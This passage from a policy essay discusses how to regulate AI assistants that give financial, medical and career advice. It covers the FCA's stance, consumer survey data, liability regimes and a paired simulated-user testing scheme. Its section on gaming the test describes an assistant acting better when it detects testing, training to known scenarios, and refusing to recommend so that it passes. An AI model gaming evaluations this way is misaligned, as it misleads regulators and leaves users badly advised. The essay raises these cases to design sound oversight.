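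The FCA responded cautiously in October. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that it was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into existing work. In the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Rusu (2026), the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said its policy was to clarify the existing boundary rather than simply expand its remit. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". The FCA set no deadline for them. Three days later, its head of consumer investments ruled out pressing for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

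### What users think protects them

There is decent evidence that people misunderstand the boundary. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research*, an online survey for the Mills Review, questioned 5,026 British consumers in April 2026. It found that 26 per cent considered tools like ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice. The figure was 57 per cent among people who had used AI for their finances.

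Yonder also asked what people could do if something went wrong after a general-purpose assistant gave them investment advice. The correct answer was that they had no formal route to complain.

| Answer | All consumers | People who use AI for personal finance |
|---|---|---|
| No formal route (correct) | 40% | 39% |
| At least one route that doesn't exist | 21% | 41% |
| Don't know | 39% | 20% |

The people most exposed to bad AI advice were no more likely than others to answer correctly, and about twice as likely to wrongly believe they had a protection. The survey can't show whether using AI made them overconfident or whether more trusting people use AI more.

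Among those who used AI for tasks such as budgeting or reviewing a pension, 61 per cent asked it to suggest what they should do based on information they had given it, which is close to the situation suitability rules were written for. More reassuringly, 62 to 80 per cent of people shopping for financial products, depending on the product, compared the AI's advice with other sources, and only 14 to 25 per cent reported following its suggestion. These figures are self-reported, so people may have checked less and followed the AI more than they said.

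A good disclaimer could correct the mistaken belief about complaints, but it wouldn't get the assistant to ask about a user's credit cards. A more useful warning would appear next to the recommendation and identify the missing fact: "I don't know whether you have debts, and if you do, this is probably the wrong choice."

### Other countries' laws and the providers' own rules

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act covers people in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Its exclusion for publishers may not cover a provider whose conversations resemble Lowe's hotline, but the provider could argue that users pay for a general assistant, not investment advice. In the European Union, a company counts as an investment firm only if investment services are its regular business, so a provider could make a similar argument there.

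Australian law may apply more broadly because of its reasonable-expectation test. But a commentary on Mondaq calls it ironic that a person can get unregulated guidance from a general AI model, while much the same service from a licensed firm is treated very differently. This gives the firms with the most experience of suitability the strongest reason not to answer people's questions.

Some American states have approached chatbots through professional licensing instead. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. New York's Senate Bill 7263, introduced the same year, would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice in fields including medicine and law if a person giving that advice would be practising without a licence. The owner could not avoid liability by telling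 users that they are talking to a machine.

Licensing laws are a poor substitute for a duty to ask. If the New York rule became law, an assistant could break it even after asking excellent questions about a user's tablets. Licensing laws also wouldn't prevent an assistant from telling her to resign without asking anything, because nobody needs a licence to give career advice. Most decisions in this area, including leaving a partner or moving abroad, fall outside any licensed profession.

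AI providers set their own rules for customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's usage policy of the same year requires businesses that offer consumers legal, medical or financial advice through Claude to have a qualified professional review it and to disclose that they use AI. These rules give a user no claim against the provider if the assistant advises her badly, and a business that ignores them mainly risks losing its account.

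### Provider, business or professional

Suppose the same user asks her pension question in a provider's own app, on her pension company's website through a chatbot that runs on the provider's model, and in the office of a licensed adviser who uses the model to draft recommendations. The model might produce the same sentence each time, but it can't owe her a duty. Mills notes that, according to the Law Commission, AI systems have no legal personality and so nobody can sue them.

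In the provider's own app, the provider is the only realistic candidate for the duty, because no other company is involved. The provider trained the model, controls what the assistant remembers, and can test whether the assistant asks about debts. At present the user carries nearly all the risk, even though she came because she didn't know the answer.

A pension company should owe the duty for the chatbot on its website. It knows its products, it may already hold the facts the chatbot needs, and it chose to offer the chatbot to customers. In Britain, the FCA already holds firms responsible for AI that third parties supply. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator repeated the point in November about AI systems that take actions, saying that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

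But the pension company can't retrain the model. An update from the provider could make the company's chatbot stop asking about debts, and the company might not find out until customers complained. The company should therefore be able to demand test results from the provider, and advance notice of any change that could affect those results. If the provider knew about a fault and didn't disclose it, the company should be able to recover from the provider any compensation it paid customers.

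A small company could also collapse before its customers complain, as many of the British Steel advisers did. Making the provider pay in that case would protect those customers, but might lead providers to refuse to serve small companies. Compulsory insurance seems a better first step.

In the adviser's office, the professional who adopts the draft as their own advice should answer for it as if they had written it. Anthropic's policy assumes this arrangement, and it works if the professional has time to think. Someone who must approve 100 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. They can check that a recommendation looks reasonable, but they are unlikely to notice that nobody asked about a visa.

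The simplest rule would put the duty on whoever offers the user advice under their own name, so that she doesn't have to work out which company trained the model.

### Suitability, loyalty and defective products

Lange's proposed fiduciary duties differ from a suitability duty mainly in how long they last and in requiring loyalty. They would last as long as the relationship, which suits an assistant that someone consults every evening for a year. They would also forbid the provider to exploit what the user says, whether or not any particular answer was bad.

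But loyalty is a vague instruction for an engineer. It doesn't specify that the assistant must ask about savings before recommending resignation, and a court might take years to decide that loyalty requires this. It is also in tension with a company's duties to its shareholders. A rule about when the assistant must ask questions is narrower and much easier to test.

Product liability instead compensates people after a defective product has harmed them. A revised EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and destroyed data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so someone who resigned on bad advice couldn't use it to recover her lost salary.

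Courts have also been reluctant to treat bad advice as a defective product. In 2021 an Austrian case reached the EU's Court of Justice over a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held, under the older directive, that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An AI assistant is partly like the newspaper because the harm comes from words, but its maker designed how it responds, which also makes it partly like a faulty machine.

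The machine comparison is stronger when the complaint is that the assistant never asks questions. In many American states, a person who claims a product was badly designed must show that the maker could reasonably have designed it differently. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to ask useful questions, which is some evidence that another design exists.

The table applies the three approaches to invented cases. The entries are interpretations, and the first column assumes a suitability duty with no extra rules about data.

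| What happened | Suitability duty | Fiduciary duty | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant told her to resign without asking about savings, and she ran out of money | Breach | Probably a breach | No claim for the lost income alone |
| It told her to stop her tablets without asking which they were, and she had a seizure and was injured | Breach | Probably a breach | Possible claim |
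| It told her to resign without asking, but she had plenty of money | Breach | Breach, on Lange's account | No claim, because she suffered no damage |
| The provider used what she said about her debts to sell advertising for loans | Not necessarily a breach | Breach | No claim |

None of the three makes the others unnecessary. A suitability duty is the only one a regulator could easily check before anyone is hurt.

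### Testing with pairs of invented users

Regulators have tested human advisers by sending clients to them, but this is slow and expensive. An AI model can play a client in thousands of conversations for much less, and it can play two clients who are identical except for one fact.

A test could use two versions of the user who hates her job, one with eight months' living expenses saved and the other with two weeks' worth. The two are otherwise identical, with no dependants, no visa and no offer elsewhere. In both versions she opens with "I hate my job. Should I quit?" and mentions her savings only if the assistant asks about money. Before the test, employment advisers agree how the difference in savings should change the advice.

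The pair passes if the assistant asks about money in both conversations before recommending anything, and its advice then differs in the right direction. It also passes if the assistant gives both users options with stated assumptions that cover having savings and not having them, because the proposed duty allows this. Suppose a regulator runs 200 pairs with these results:

| Result | Pairs | Outcome |
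|---|---|---|
| Asked both users, and the advice changed correctly | 120 | Pass |
| Gave both users options with stated assumptions | 20 | Pass |
| Asked both users, but the advice didn't change correctly | 30 | Fail |
| Recommended something to at least one user without asking | 30 | Fail |

The pass rate is 140 out of 200, or 70 per cent. The usual formula for a 95 per cent margin of error gives

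1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) = 0.064

so the true rate is probably between about 64 and 76 per cent. If the regulator required 75 per cent, this test couldn't settle whether the assistant fell short. The same pass rate from 800 pairs would have a margin of 3.2 points, and the assistant would clearly have failed.

The table also separates two faults that need different fixes. In 30 pairs the assistant didn't ask, and in another 30 it asked but used the answer poorly. A regulator can investigate the second fault further by repeating the test with the savings stated in the opening message. If the assistant still gives both users the same advice, requiring it to ask more questions won't help.

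Some passes will be due to luck. An assistant that always asks about savings, but ignores the answer and recommends quitting or staying at random, would give the right advice to both users in a quarter of the pairs. Running each pair twice and requiring the assistant to pass both times would cut that to one in sixteen.

The margin of error also assumes that the 200 pairs are independent, which they won't be if somebody writes 20 scenarios and rewords each one ten times. An assistant that fails one version of the visa scenario will probably fail others. The correction is to multiply the margin by

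√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten versions and a ρ of 0.3, the margin grows from 6.4 points to about 12. Writing 200 different scenarios is more work but gives a much more informative test.

For the most dangerous decisions, a pass rate of 70 or even 95 per cent would be terrible. A regulator might want fewer than one failure in 100 when users ask about stopping an epilepsy drug. An assistant that failed 1 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. So 300 straight passes would be reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, while 20 straight passes would show very little.

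An AI judge like Ghate and colleagues', which agreed with people on more than 95 per cent of its decisions, is accurate enough to distinguish a pass rate of 70 per cent from one of 90 per cent, but not to find one failure in 100 conversations, because its mistakes would outnumber the failures. People would have to read every conversation the judge marked as a failure and a sample of those it passed.

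Results with simulated users may not carry over to real people, so a regulator should also run a smaller test with volunteers who bring their own circumstances, as in the 2012 bank visits. If the assistant scores 90 per cent with simulated users and 50 per cent with volunteers, the regulator should give more weight to the volunteer result. The FCA has published research on testing language models for consumer guidance, though it said the work set no expectations for firms.

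### Gaming the test

A provider that knows the test scenarios can train its assistant to pass them. If every test depends on savings, the assistant will learn to ask about savings and may never ask about a visa. The regulator should keep its scenarios secret, replace them after use, and choose the fact each one depends on at random from a long public list. The list can be public because a provider that trains its assistant to ask about everything on it at the right moment has done what the duty requires.

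The assistant might also behave better when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with software that detected laboratory conditions and cut emissions until the test was over. An assistant could do it without the provider intending it, because messages written for invented users are unusually tidy and a model can detect that. The test should use ordinary accounts in the public app and copy the way people really write, including spelling mistakes and long digressions.

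An assistant could pass the test by asking every user twelve questions. To catch this, the regulator can include requests that need no questions, such as for a recipe or the length of a notice period, and count how often the assistant asks anyway. The regulator can also include pairs of users who differ only in something irrelevant, such as whether they work in accounts or marketing. Both should get the same advice, so an assistant that has learned to change its advice in response to any answer will fail.

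The easiest way for an assistant to pass is to refuse to recommend anything, because the duty starts only with a recommendation. The regulator should therefore publish how often each assistant declined to make a recommendation after learning all the decisive facts. An assistant that declined 90 per cent of the time would be nearly useless, even with a perfect pass rate.

Someone independent has to run the tests. A provider that could choose its own auditor, and replace a strict one, might get results as favourable as those the Pembrokeshire firm got from its outside reviewer. It would be better if providers paid a levy and the regulator chose the auditor.

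### Keeping records of conversations

A major advantage of testing with invented users is that it requires no real person's data. However, it can't show whether a particular user was badly advised. To prove that she was, a user needs a record of her conversation.

If providers had to keep every such conversation, they would hold an enormous collection of information about people's debts, illnesses, affairs and immigration problems, which hackers and divorce lawyers would want. The duty also wouldn't exempt providers from data protection law. British regulators working through the DRCF, a forum for digital regulation, told a business in informal advice that their separate regimes can apply to the same facts and that a company must comply with each.

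Supervision can use a small random sample of conversations instead of a complete archive. If a million people ask an assistant about major decisions in a month, sampling one in 1,000 gives 1,000 conversations to review. If 70 per cent passed, the margin of error would be under 3 percentage points. The provider could sample only users who had agreed, remove names and addresses, and delete the conversations after the review. Even with her name removed, a small-town head teacher with a rare illness may still be identifiable from her story. People who agree may also differ from those who don't, so the sample would help check the paired test but not replace it.

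For complaints, the user could keep the record instead. The provider would give her a digitally signed copy of the conversation, so anyone could later check that nobody had altered it. It would delete its own copy once she no longer wanted the conversation in her history. If she complained two years later, she could produce the transcript, and the provider couldn't falsely claim that the assistant had asked about her savings.

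Many users would lose the file or never save it, which would make it harder for them to prove their case. The alternative is to store everyone's private information for the benefit of the few who complain. Some users will have good reason to want no copy anywhere. For example, someone planning to leave a partner who reads her phone should be able to refuse the record, and the assistant should tell her she can before it asks where she could safely go.
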